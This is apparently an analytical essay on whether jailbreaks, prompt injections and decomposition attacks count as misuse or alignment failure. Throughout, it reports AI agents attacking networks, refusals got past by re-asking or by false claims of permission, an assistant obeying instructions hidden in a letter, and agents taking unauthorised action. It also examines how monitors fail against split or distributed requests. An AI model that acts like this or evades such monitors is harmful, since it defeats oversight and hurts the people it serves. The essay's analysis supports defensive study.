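*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents' behaviour is best described as planning. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

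The test still differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one built-in Windows protection. The network had automatic security software but nobody watching it, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

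These results are compatible with the finding that models' failures become more incoherent as tasks get longer, because Hägele and colleagues measured what failures consist of, not how often they happen. An agent whose rare failures are completely random can still finish a very long attack most of the time. This is a practical version of the critics' objection, and it means that incoherence offers little reassurance about agents that seldom fail.

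The results help the sceptic by weakening the reply that an attacker is limited to human planning, at least where the target is a computer network. AISI chose the goal, and the agents did the other four planning jobs. But breaking into one simulated company is not a catastrophe, and the agents exploited ordinary weaknesses in software and networks, not the errors of another AI model. Researchers have hardly tested whether an AI planner could collect and chain a different model's failures outside a board game. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might steer them past the points where they get stuck.

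An attacker who wanted to use one of the Astra models this way would first have to get past its safeguards, though a single jailbreak could be enough. He may not need a jailbreak for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found that the safeguards of the leading open-weight models were barely an obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its shorter hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

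These models are less capable, however. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July, stalled after getting about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out some seven months earlier. AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A human planner would be much help only in the second case.

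In all of these simulations, a person set the goal, but an AI planner might sometimes act without being given one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

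## Misuse or alignment failure: the arguments for each label

The basic reason for calling the theft misuse is that the fraudster, not the bank's assistant, set out to take the customer's savings. But the assistant did three things that neither its developer nor the bank wanted, and this is the basic reason for calling the theft an alignment failure. Both sides can accept both facts, so the dispute is about which one should decide the label.

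### A person intended the harm

Many definitions of misuse depend on who wanted the result. Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes the usual way of sorting AI disasters. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but an error caused it. Grace doubts that these categories help much with specific scenarios. CS161's *Discussion 14* (2026), an exercise sheet from a computer security course at Berkeley, makes a similar distinction. It defines misuse as a human using the model as a tool for a harmful task, and misalignment as the model itself pursuing a goal its operators don't want. The bank theft is misuse under both sets of definitions, because the fraudster wanted it and the assistant went back to answering customers after each error.

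People who favour the misuse label often point out that we don't blame a tool, such as a kitchen knife, for what a criminal does with it. They also note that con artists regularly trick kind, honest people. A grandmother who sends money to a man posing as her grandson has acted against her own wishes, but her family wouldn't conclude that she has bad values. On this view, a model that gives in to a clever lie is in the same position. Requiring it never to do anything its maker dislikes, however hard a user tries, would hold it to a standard that people don't meet either.

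The "misuse" label also helps distinguish jailbreaks from bad behaviour that nobody was trying to produce. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and manipulative towards users who had not tried to provoke it. Neither Microsoft nor those users seemed to want this. If we call both that and a jailbreak "misalignment", we can no longer tell from the word whether a person was trying to produce the behaviour.

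Comparing the model to a knife used in a stabbing is weak, because no manufacturer trains a knife to refuse to stab people. Comparing it to a grandmother deceived by a con artist is better, but the con artist has to find her first, and she can hang up and call her daughter. A fraudster can approach an AI assistant anonymously a hundred times in an evening, and every copy of it has the same weaknesses. If forged letters fooled a bank clerk every week, his manager wouldn't call him disloyal but would move him to a job where he didn't handle letters. The grandmother comparison therefore gives us a reason to think the model isn't malicious, but much less reason to trust it with the job.

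### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind work out the distinction in more detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They divide the risks from AI into four areas, mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intentions.

| Area | Definition | Main source of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Against the developer's intent, a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm" | The user is an adversary | An AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
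| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI is an adversary | An AI system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong, and human checkers accept them |
| Mistakes | The AI system directly causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, but "did not know" that they would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance |
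| Structural risks | Harm arises from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI generates most information, and people no longer know what to trust |

Shah and colleagues discuss jailbreaks under misuse. They want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests and to make sure jailbreaks don't defeat this training. Testers would then look for new jailbreaks when they check the defences against misuse.

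Their definition of misalignment could also cover many jailbreaks, because they use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. For them, an AI's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The factor counts even if the system can't put it into words, as long as researchers could detect it with a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. By this standard, a lending model that turns down more applicants from a minority group can be misaligned, although it has no plan against anyone.

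An extrinsic reason comes from the surrounding situation. For example, an AI might tell someone a joke about death that would normally be funny, without knowing that the person is at a funeral. Shah and colleagues count this as a mistake.

Suppose the fraudster disguises his question about payments as a scene in a novel, and the assistant explains the rule. If a probe would show that the assistant registered the question as one it should refuse, it had an intrinsic reason for a harmful answer, and the jailbreak looks like misalignment as well as misuse. If the disguise kept the assistant from registering the problem at all, it is harder to say that the assistant knew it should refuse.

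The definitions allow both labels at once. Shah and colleagues describe their four areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and expect many real cases to be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help steal its own parameters. They chose the areas because each calls for different defences, and they suggest that a mixed case should get the defences from each area involved. Their paper therefore doesn't support the claim that a jailbreak can't be an alignment failure.

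### Departing from what the developer wanted

The most direct argument for calling a jailbreak an alignment failure is that the model did something its developer trained it not to do. The assistant explained the payment rule even though its developer had trained it not to. It wasn't aligned with its developer, though one could call it aligned with the fraudster because it did what he wanted.

The training methods support this argument, because developers teach refusals with the same methods they use for alignment in general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, another language model gives the feedback. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (2025) describe such methods as perhaps the central effort to make models resist adversarial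 inputs. They write that if developers eliminated jailbreaks, people would consider the model aligned, "at least in this respect". A model that still falls for jailbreaks would then be less than fully aligned in the same respect.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also explain how a jailbreak can exploit conflicts between the aims of a model's training. Developers typically want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, which isn't always possible at once. A customer who asks how payments work deserves a helpful and honest answer, but the assistant should withhold some details to prevent harm. The fraudster rewords his question until the assistant's aim of helping outweighs its aim of preventing harm. The developer has already trained the assistant to help people who ask questions, so the fraudster doesn't have to give it a new motive.

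One reply is that nobody knows what a developer really wants. It may have added the refusals mainly to avoid bad publicity and not much mind if a persistent user gets round them. The jailbreak would then break the developer's public rules but hardly go against its wishes. However, this reasoning would excuse any misbehaviour, since we could always guess that the developer secretly approved. Some developers also now publish detailed rules for their models, which are a better guide than guesses about their motives.

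A more serious objection is that a system can behave in ways its makers don't want without being misaligned. KataGo lost to Pelrine fourteen times, although its creator wanted it to win, but its goal was correct. Similarly, a calculator that gives the wrong sum is broken rather than misaligned. To show misalignment, one has to trace the unwanted behavior to what the model aims at or is disposed to do, and not just to something it can't do.

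It is difficult to tell why a refusal failed. The assistant refused the payment question when it was asked plainly, so it had learned something about which questions to refuse. When it answered the same question as part of a novel, it may have failed to recognise the question, or it may have recognised it but given more weight to being helpful. The transcript would look the same in both cases. Researchers might be able to tell them apart with a probe, so this part of the argument over labels is at least partly empirical.

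### How much provocation it takes

Some people who think the grandmother comparison is too generous have adapted it. A grandmother who would hit someone only if she were drugged isn't a violent person, but one who would do it over a mild insult is, even though somebody provoked her in both cases. By analogy, a model that gives in only after weeks of expert work may be well aligned, while one that gives in to a single polite lie is not. On this view, alignment comes in degrees, measured by how much provocation it takes to overcome it.

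This explains why jailbreaks can seem so different. The attacker in the 14-company case got coding agents to break into businesses by telling them he had permission, a lie that takes one sentence, while the operator of Operation Snowball used a very long jailbreak prompt. On the face of it, the success of the one-sentence lie is much better evidence that a model has a bad disposition.

However, the long prompt also takes a second to paste in once somebody has written it. An input can be much harder to find than to reuse. An adversary program needed a large amount of computing to find the ring attack on KataGo, but Pelrine could then win by hand. We should consider the effort of reuse when judging how dangerous a model is, because attackers share and sell what they find. The effort of finding an input seems more relevant to the model's disposition, since it shows how far somebody had to push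 before the model did something wrong.

Neither figure shows whether an ordinary user could set off the failure by accident. A worried customer might happen to phrase the payment question in the way that makes the assistant explain the rule, even if an attacker needed a long search to find that wording. Such a failure should count against the model however hard the attacker worked, because the customer isn't trying to cause it.

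The threshold also fails to separate bad values from gullibility. A man who hits his neighbour over a mild insult and a man who gives his neighbour's key to somebody in a fake uniform both do harm with little prompting, but only the first wants to hurt anyone. The false story about a security test works more like the uniform, because breaking into a company with its permission is legitimate work and a model usually can't check whether the permission exists.

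Defenders of the threshold can answer that gullibility is also a disposition. If misalignment includes acting on dispositions that nobody intended, a model that believes the same lie in session after session is misaligned, even if it is kind. This is a fair reading of the definition, and a long run of similar failures supports it much better than the three unrelated errors at the bank do. But "misaligned" then covers both a harmless kind of character and a dangerous one, and people who hear the word will probably think of the dangerous one.

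### When the user is innocent

The word "misuse" fits prompt injection less well than it fits a jailbreak. The fraudster was a user when he typed the jailbreak into the chat window, but he never touched the assistant when he posted the letter. The bank was the user then, and it was properly using the assistant to file its post.

Read strictly, Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse excludes this case, because it requires a user who intentionally instructs the system to do harm. Two wider versions in their paper cover the letter. One is their looser description of a human who deliberately uses the system to cause harm. The other is an older definition of malicious use, which they compare with their own and which includes a person who "compromises an AI system" to undermine somebody else's security.

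OpenAI instead treats injections as one cause of "misaligned goals", a risk listed in its *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out how its models should behave. A model has misaligned goals if it pursues the wrong objective because it is misaligned, misunderstood the task, or was misled by a third party, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website. On this account, the bank's assistant had a misaligned goal when it obeyed the letter. But misalignment is only one of the possible causes, so the assistant itself need not have been misaligned. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the document, calls misaligned goals "a bit of a super-category" and suggests dividing it up by why the model is trying to do the wrong thing, which is the division we need for the argument over labels.

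The case for calling an injection an alignment failure is that the model follows a stranger's instructions against the interests of the people it works for. It may also break an explicit rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, quotes a rule that models must by default treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow". An OpenAI model that obeyed the faint line in the letter would have violated this rule. Whoever forged the letter had no standing to tell the assistant anything, whereas the fraudster's chat at least involved a person with some standing to ask it questions.

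### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this type of failure a "confused deputy" problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file where the compiler would put information for finding errors in their code.

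The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the error information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there. The error information overwrote the billing records.

Hardy has trouble finding a line of code to blame. The part of the compiler that wrote to the customer's chosen file was correct when a programmer wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare let the compiler write in its own directory. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It was a deputy because it acted on the authority of others, using the company's to write the statistics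 and the customer's to write the error information, and it was confused because it had no way to keep the two apart.

The bank's assistant is in a similar position. It has the bank's authority to change any customer's record, and it reads mail from anyone. The fraudster had no authority to change the phone number, so he got the assistant to use the bank's. This explanation doesn't require the assistant to have goals or the bank to have misused it. It puts much of the blame on whoever gave an assistant with that authority mail from strangers to read.

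Security companies have begun to treat some injections as ordinary software flaws. SC Media reports that Microsoft gave a prompt injection in Copilot Studio a CVE number, an identifier from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A security firm involved in the April 2026 disclosure called this highly unusual. We don't classify web browser flaws as misuse or misalignment, and perhaps we shouldn't classify injections that way either.

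But the comparison with the compiler is limited. Hardy could fix the compiler with what he calls a capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The customer would supply a key to one file, and the compiler could use only that key for the customer's output. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks that, unlike the classical kind, they can't be completely fixed. To limit the damage, he passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. While reading a letter, the bank's assistant would then have no more power over the records than the letter's writer has.

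The compiler also differs from a language model in a way that favours the alignment label. Nobody had designed it to screen file names. Developers do train language models to ignore instructions in the documents they process, and the best recent models ignore nearly all of them in tests. When an injection works, the model has learned whose instructions to follow, but imperfectly, and it is reasonable to call the remaining gap a small failure of alignment. Whoever gave such a model the power to change phone numbers also made a mistake, much as Tymshare did with its compiler.

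### A coalition of humans and AIs

Richard Ngo would abandon the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which draws on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction made more sense when AIs were tools. As AIs become agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to pursue a goal on its own. After that instruction, he argues, it will behave much like an AI that chose the same goal itself.

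Ngo also thinks that the two problems require similar technical work. Developers need many of the same tools to monitor users for misuse as to monitor an AI for misalignment. Somebody may have planted a backdoor that makes a model behave completely differently when it receives a certain input, and a deceptive model might also change its behaviour under certain conditions. In both cases, researchers have to look for inputs that trigger a radical change. Ngo also compares jailbreaks with secret messages between AIs, because in each case a model receives an input that leads it to do harm.

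He thinks that for governments, it matters more who is involved. Openly releasing powerful models looks dangerous if we worry about terrorists building biological weapons, but it might help defenders if we worry about states, which will have such models anyway. Misalignment varies in the same way, since a misaligned AI on one isolated server poses a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

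He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". It could be a terrorist group, a company that breaks the law or something much larger. He argues that we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

The proposal works well for an agent that has adopted an attacker's goal. In the version of the bank story where a single jailbreak gets the assistant to adopt the theft as its goal, the fraudster checks on it every evening and the assistant does the rest. The two might well be called a coalition, although stealing a bank balance would give them little power. Once they are working together, it would be hard to say how much of the danger comes from each.

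It works less well for isolated failures. In the original story, the assistant works for the bank before and after each error and is not part of any coalition. The fraudster exploits the assistant from outside, as he exploits the bank's postal address. As the removal test showed, anyone who wants to stop the theft also needs to know who is in charge.

### Aligned with whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether better alignment could make misuse more likely. They define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of a group they call the alignment target, which might be the developers, the users or all of humanity. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, but they think a milder form of the problem may exist today.

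The starting point is a simple argument by the philosopher Friederich. A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so an operator who wants to dominate other people gets a very powerful helper. A misaligned AGI would be of little use to him because he couldn't rely on it to carry out a multi-step plan, and it might try to take power for itself instead. So as alignment improves, the danger of an AI takeover falls and the danger of misuse rises.

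Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this follows from the meaning of the word. If the target includes everyone whose interests count morally, there is no one outside it for the AI to harm. They also distinguish static alignment, in which the AI's goals match the target's now, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the target's goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a person with a long and changing plan. Partial alignment can turn out well if the AI is aligned enough not to seize power but not so obedient that anyone can use it for a catastrophe. It can turn out badly if the AI is obedient enough for one catastrophic misuse but still wants power for itself.

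In practice, they find the trade-off plausible. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to give accurate help with a dangerous project. Training for harmlessness counters this, but they argue that a model without the helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. Bad actors who can retrain a model can also use the same methods to replace its goals, and fairly little retraining can undo its refusals.

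Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman agent with its own goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, but they doubt that many people want an assistant that intentionally resists their requests. Some safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals from outside. But whoever gains control of a corrigible system can also give it new goals.

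The paper discusses only a few alignment methods and calls the matter "necessarily speculative". The documented campaigns offer some support on a smaller scale. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's unreliable reports, and a more honest model would have been more useful to them for spying.

The trade-off also shows why both labels can be right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about an AI that training has made controllable but not resistant to misuse, which means training has achieved one of its aims and missed another. "Misuse" describes what an attacker does with the model's obedience and "alignment failure" describes its lack of resistance, and the attacker needs both conditions.

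The trade-off matters less in the pure case, where the attacker depends on the model's errors. KataGo's creator succeeded in training it to try to win, but Pelrine gained nothing from that success. A decomposition attack is at the other extreme, because the attacker wants a model that does exactly what each user asks.

### Four cases

We apply the definitions to four cases in the table below. In the first, a user jailbreaks the bank's assistant to learn the payment rule. In the second, another attacker gets an agent to falsify an audit record by splitting the job into six innocent requests, and the agent remembers none of the earlier ones. In the third, the assistant obeys the line hidden in the letter. In the fourth, a single jailbreak gets the assistant to adopt the theft as its task, and the assistant plans and carries out the rest.

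The misuse column uses the wider definition, which requires a person but not necessarily a user. The next column uses Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, and the last uses the Berkeley course's definition.

| Case | A person uses the model to cause harm | The model knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent | The model pursues a goal its operator doesn't want |
|---|---|---|---|
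| Jailbreaking user | Yes | Only if the model registers that it should refuse | Hardly, as it just answers a question |
| Decomposed task | Yes | No | No |
| Injected agent | Yes, but the person isn't the user | Only if the model registers that it shouldn't obey the line | For one action at most |
| Planning after one jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes at the bank, but not if the attacker is the operator |

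A person uses the model to do harm in all four cases, so "misuse" is an uncontroversial label. But it isn't very informative, because it applies equally to a model that resists nothing and a model that gives way once in a million attempts.

The decomposed task is the clearest case of misuse alone. The sixth request is harmful because of its connection with the other five, which the agent can't see. The agent is in a similar position to the AI that joked at a funeral, but Shah and colleagues would not call this case a mistake, because they use that term only when the user didn't intend the harm.

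When the model plans for itself, the attack is both misuse and an alignment failure, because the model can hardly plan to evade the clerk who restores the old phone number without registering that the bank wants the old number there. Whether a model is misaligned also depends on whose wishes count. In the documented campaigns, the attackers ran the agents themselves, so an agent that kept attacking on the message "Go on" was doing what its operator wanted. It was not misaligned by the Berkeley definition, though it may well have been if the developer's wishes are what count. At the bank, the fraudster isn't the operator, so both definitions give the same answer.

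The injected agent causes the most disagreement. Read literally, Google DeepMind's definitions classify it as a mistake, because the user intended no harm and the assistant may not have known of any. But Shah and colleagues describe mistakes as failures without an adversary, and this case has one. OpenAI would say the assistant had a misaligned goal. CS161 separates attacks on the model itself, which include adversarial inputs, from attacks in which a person uses an AI as a tool. The letter fits the first category, but the theft as a whole looks more like the second.

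Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which explains the company's 2026 revision of its categories, sorts failures by the source of the agent's new goal. Cisco used to separate jailbreaks from prompt injections, but it found them hard to distinguish and now puts both under "goal hijacking". If an agent changes its goal without an identifiable outside instruction, Cisco calls this goal drift and classes it as a failure of the agent's autonomy. Cisco separates hijacking from drift because they call for different controls. The jailbroken planner counts as hijacked, since the fraudster gave it the goal. If the planner then began robbing other customers without anyone suggesting it, Cisco would have reason to record an autonomy failure as well.

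People who label the bank case differently can all agree that an attacker intended harm, the assistant obeyed text it should have ignored, and the bank had given the assistant the power to change records. They disagree about which of these facts the label should describe. The case of the injected agent probably needs several labels: the attacker misused the system, the model had a small alignment failure, and the bank designed the system badly. The jailbreaking user also misuses an imperfectly aligned model, but we would have to look inside the model to know how much its disposition contributed.

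### Whether the chain changes the verdict on a step

If the fraudster had lost his nerve, thrown away the electricity bill and never rung the bank, the assistant would still have made the same error with the letter. Shah and colleagues make this point more generally. They treat misalignment as a property of the AI system, so one can assess it for a specific input by examining the model, whereas assessing misuse requires looking at the wider context.

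Our judgment of whether a request was misuse can therefore change when we learn about the rest of the chain. A curious customer could ask the assistant about payments in the same words as the fraudster without misusing it. The later steps show what the fraudster wanted the answer for. In a decomposition attack, they may be the only evidence that any of the requests was misuse.

If the model can see the chain of requests, the chain does affect the verdict on alignment. Suppose the agent in the audit case remembers the first five requests. The sixth is still worded like ordinary office work, but together with the first five it gives the agent enough information to predict what the finished job will do. If the agent continues, the cause of the harm lies partly in the agent itself.

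When the model itself is pursuing the plan, judging its steps one by one would be misleading. Changing a phone number is normal work for the bank's assistant, and it becomes part of a theft only because the assistant does it for that purpose. Cisco tells its classifiers of autonomy failures to examine an agent's whole course of action, and to distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that continues towards harm. This makes sense for an agent that has taken on a goal.

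Adding up the assistant's three isolated errors in the same way would make less sense. The campaign as a whole was misuse. One or two of the errors may have been small alignment failures, but together they wouldn't amount to a large one even if the customer had lost ten million pounds, because nothing in the assistant connected them.

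## What the label implies for robustness work

If a harm is labelled misuse, the developer may conclude that it can respond by finding the person responsible, closing their account and calling the police, and that it matters less whether anyone can fool the model. If the harm is labelled an alignment failure, the developer has to fix the model. On this view, the bank theft calls for better fraud detection if it was misuse and a more robust assistant if it was an alignment failure.

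### Watching users instead of hardening models

Aidan O'Gara and two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, debated a version of this when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were among the leading models. Both sides classed the harm as misuse. O'Gara argued that this was a good reason to work on robustness. He worried that AI would soon help terrorists build biological weapons, and thought a model that reliably refused could prevent that. But the models of the time didn't refuse reliably. Students in a class at MIT had used a jailbreak to get past ChatGPT's refusals to help with biological weapons, and one automated attack worked on GPT-4 in 46.9 per cent of attempts.

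Ryan Greenblatt, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, replied in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could probably prevent such catastrophes with models no more robust than Claude 2. He assumed the attackers would be a small team without top experts and would need many hours of advice from the model. That would take hundreds or possibly thousands of requests, and the company would have to catch only one.

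Under his plan for biology, the company removes the riskiest biology from its main model's training data and offers a second model trained on it, at perhaps five times the price. Customers who want the second model must prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several monitoring models check the requests and answers. Some see only the request and others only the answer, or a random paraphrase, which makes it harder to write one text that gets past them all. Human experts read whatever the monitors rate as most suspicious. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the customer and informs the FBI. The company also permanently bans anyone who attempts a jailbreak, so attackers can't keep trying until something works.

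O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors, which attackers can fool like any other model. Having people read every request instead would be expensive. If a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who paid $20 a month, sent 300 requests in that time and someone earning $5 an hour spent 15 seconds reading each one, the reading would cost $6.25. At $15 an hour, it would cost $18.75. A monitor that dismissed 99 per cent of requests as safe would cut that cost by 99 per cent, but it would be reliable only if attackers couldn't get their own requests dismissed too.

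Greenblatt replied that published attacks had high success rates because the researchers could try again and again, which the bans he proposed would prevent. O'Gara agreed that bans would probably help a lot. But as far as he knew, Anthropic didn't ban Claude users who attempted misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan.

Greenblatt and O'Gara disagreed less than one might expect. Greenblatt wrote that more robust models would still help considerably. O'Gara thought that a monitor good enough for the plan was probably possible already, and that robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10 per cent of AI safety research. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether the monitors would still work against attackers who adapted to them.

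### Catching one request in twenty

Greenblatt's monitors don't have to be very good. He supposes that the company can afford to have experts read 0.1 per cent of all requests, so the monitors may flag one harmless request in a thousand. At that setting, he supposes, they catch a competent attacker's harmful request only 5 per cent of the time. If the attack takes 100 requests, the chance that the monitors miss every one is

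0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

so they catch the attacker 99.4 per cent of the time. The formula that gave a persistent attacker such good odds at each step of a chain now favours the defender, who needs only one success.

The result is sensitive to both numbers. The table gives the chance of catching the attacker at least once.

| Harmful requests the attack needs | Monitors catch 5% of them | Monitors catch 1% | Monitors catch 0.1% |
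|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 9.5% |

The plan offers little protection against an experienced team stuck on a single problem. Greenblatt mentions that one to 30 very good answers might be enough. He doubts they would help much with bioterrorism but recognises that this could be a crux. In the last column, the monitors flag harmful and harmless requests equally often, so the company would do just as well by picking requests at random.

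A 0.6 per cent chance of escaping is also less reassuring if many groups try, because with 200 independent groups, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70 per cent. Greenblatt suggests that the company should shut the service down or pay for much stricter monitoring if the FBI has more than three open investigations into weapons work done with its models. This policy would work well if the groups came one after another, but less well if they all started in the same month.

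Honest customers also send a lot of requests. If a biologist sends 1,000 harmless ones, there is a 63 per cent chance that the monitors flag at least one. The company therefore can't ban people for a flag alone, and the plan needs human readers who can tell a vaccine project from a weapons project.

For cybercrime, Greenblatt accepts lower reliability. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expects models to do harm mainly by making the work cheaper, and he guesses that $100 million of damage would take more than 100,000 requests. An AI company could therefore miss many of those requests and still prevent a disaster. This standard is reasonable for limiting total damage, but it would not have helped any of the 14 companies that a beginner broke into with a stolen agent.

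### Twenty accounts instead of one

Now suppose that the attacker spreads his 100 requests over 20 accounts that the company can't link. Each account sends five requests, and the chance that the monitors flag none of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The company still has a 99.4 per cent chance of flagging at least one request, but each flag exposes only one account. On average, the company bans four or five of the 20, and the attacker continues with the rest. If he replaces each banned account and repeats the flagged request, he needs about 24 accounts to get all his answers.

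A ban therefore no longer ends the campaign, but it does force the attacker to use another account. Setting up 24 accounts is hard if each requires a different passport, but takes only an afternoon if each requires just an email address. Greenblatt's plan includes identity checks for the biology model for this reason, but he concedes that they may not be possible for a company's general service, where the cybercrime would happen.

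Identity checks also show who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. In the 14-company case, a passport check would have identified the software developer whose copy of Claude the attacker was using.

### A method that works every time

The 99.4 per cent figure assumes that the monitors have an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each request. If they instead caught every request from one attacker in 20 and none from the other 19, they would still catch 5 per cent of harmful requests on average. But they would stop only 5 per cent of campaigns, however long the campaigns lasted.

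Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, and closer to the second case if they have a jailbreak they can reuse. Greenblatt says his plan would fail against someone who could jailbreak the main model while consistently getting past the monitors. He hopes the differences between the monitors make this very hard. To check, he wants the company to hire teams of biologists and language model experts to attack its system. They would practise on a mock-up built from open models, then try to make about 50 dangerous requests without getting caught. If they succeeded, the company would know that its chances of catching each request were far from independent.

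### Attackers without an account to close

The choice between watching users and resisting jailbreaks hardly matters for openly released models. Greenblatt says his approach doesn't help with them, because nobody has to ask the developer for access. He would keep models that make biological weapons much easier to build from open release until the world has better defences. Robustness doesn't help much either, since anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, and in Operation Snowball a long jailbreak prompt was enough. AISI calls open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

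An attacker can also move between companies. When Claude refused a request, CyberCartel's system sent it to another developer's model, and it could do the same if its account were closed.

The inference fails most clearly for prompt injection. The bank was the assistant's user when the fraudster's letter arrived, so monitoring users would have revealed nothing, and a ban would have punished the victim. The bank could have used a model to monitor its incoming post, but that model would also have been exposed to whatever strangers sent. The remaining options are to make the assistant more robust or give it less power over the records.

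### When every request looks harmless

Greenblatt's 5 per cent was an assumption, and decomposition attacks are the strongest challenge to it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much these attacks achieve and how easily a monitor can detect them.

The researchers needed questions that weak models can't answer, that well-guarded models refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. GPT-4.1 produced thousands of candidates by rewriting existing multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge to make them more harmful. Only about 1 per cent passed all the filters, which left 50 questions on biology. They made another 15 on cybersecurity. They treated an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it.

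The attack worked like the automated decomposition of Jones and colleagues. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split the questions and chose the final answers. On its own, Qwen got about a quarter of the questions right, roughly the same as guessing. The table shows the share of biology questions that attackers got right with four of the guarded models.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Improved split attack |
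|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks much better than the other models, but this protected it far less against the split attack. It still refused or failed to answer about half of the smaller questions.

The guarded model also helped attackers less when their own model was stronger than a small Qwen. Qwen2.5-72B got 68 per cent right by itself and 78 per cent with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B got 73 per cent with or without that help, although its score is probably inflated because a Qwen3 model was among those whose agreement defined the correct answers. In cybersecurity, splitting the questions helped attackers less, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of the original questions.

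Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A standard guard model scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

They then tried stateful monitoring, which means checking a user's requests together over time instead of one by one. The researchers kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history rather than the most recent ones, because an attacker can hide harmful requests by sending dozens of innocent questions after each one. They then had a larger model, Llama-3-70B, judge the suspicious prompts as a group. This raised its score from 0.71 to 0.86.

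Attackers could still hide quite well by mixing their harmful requests with many harmless ones. When one prompt in 1,000 was harmful and the monitors were set to catch 90 per cent of the harmful cases, about 14 per cent of the stateful monitor's flags were correct, compared with 0.3 per cent for a monitor that judged each prompt alone. The stateful monitor therefore raised about six false alarms for every correct flag, which might be tolerable if a person reviews the flags, but not if each flag closes an account.

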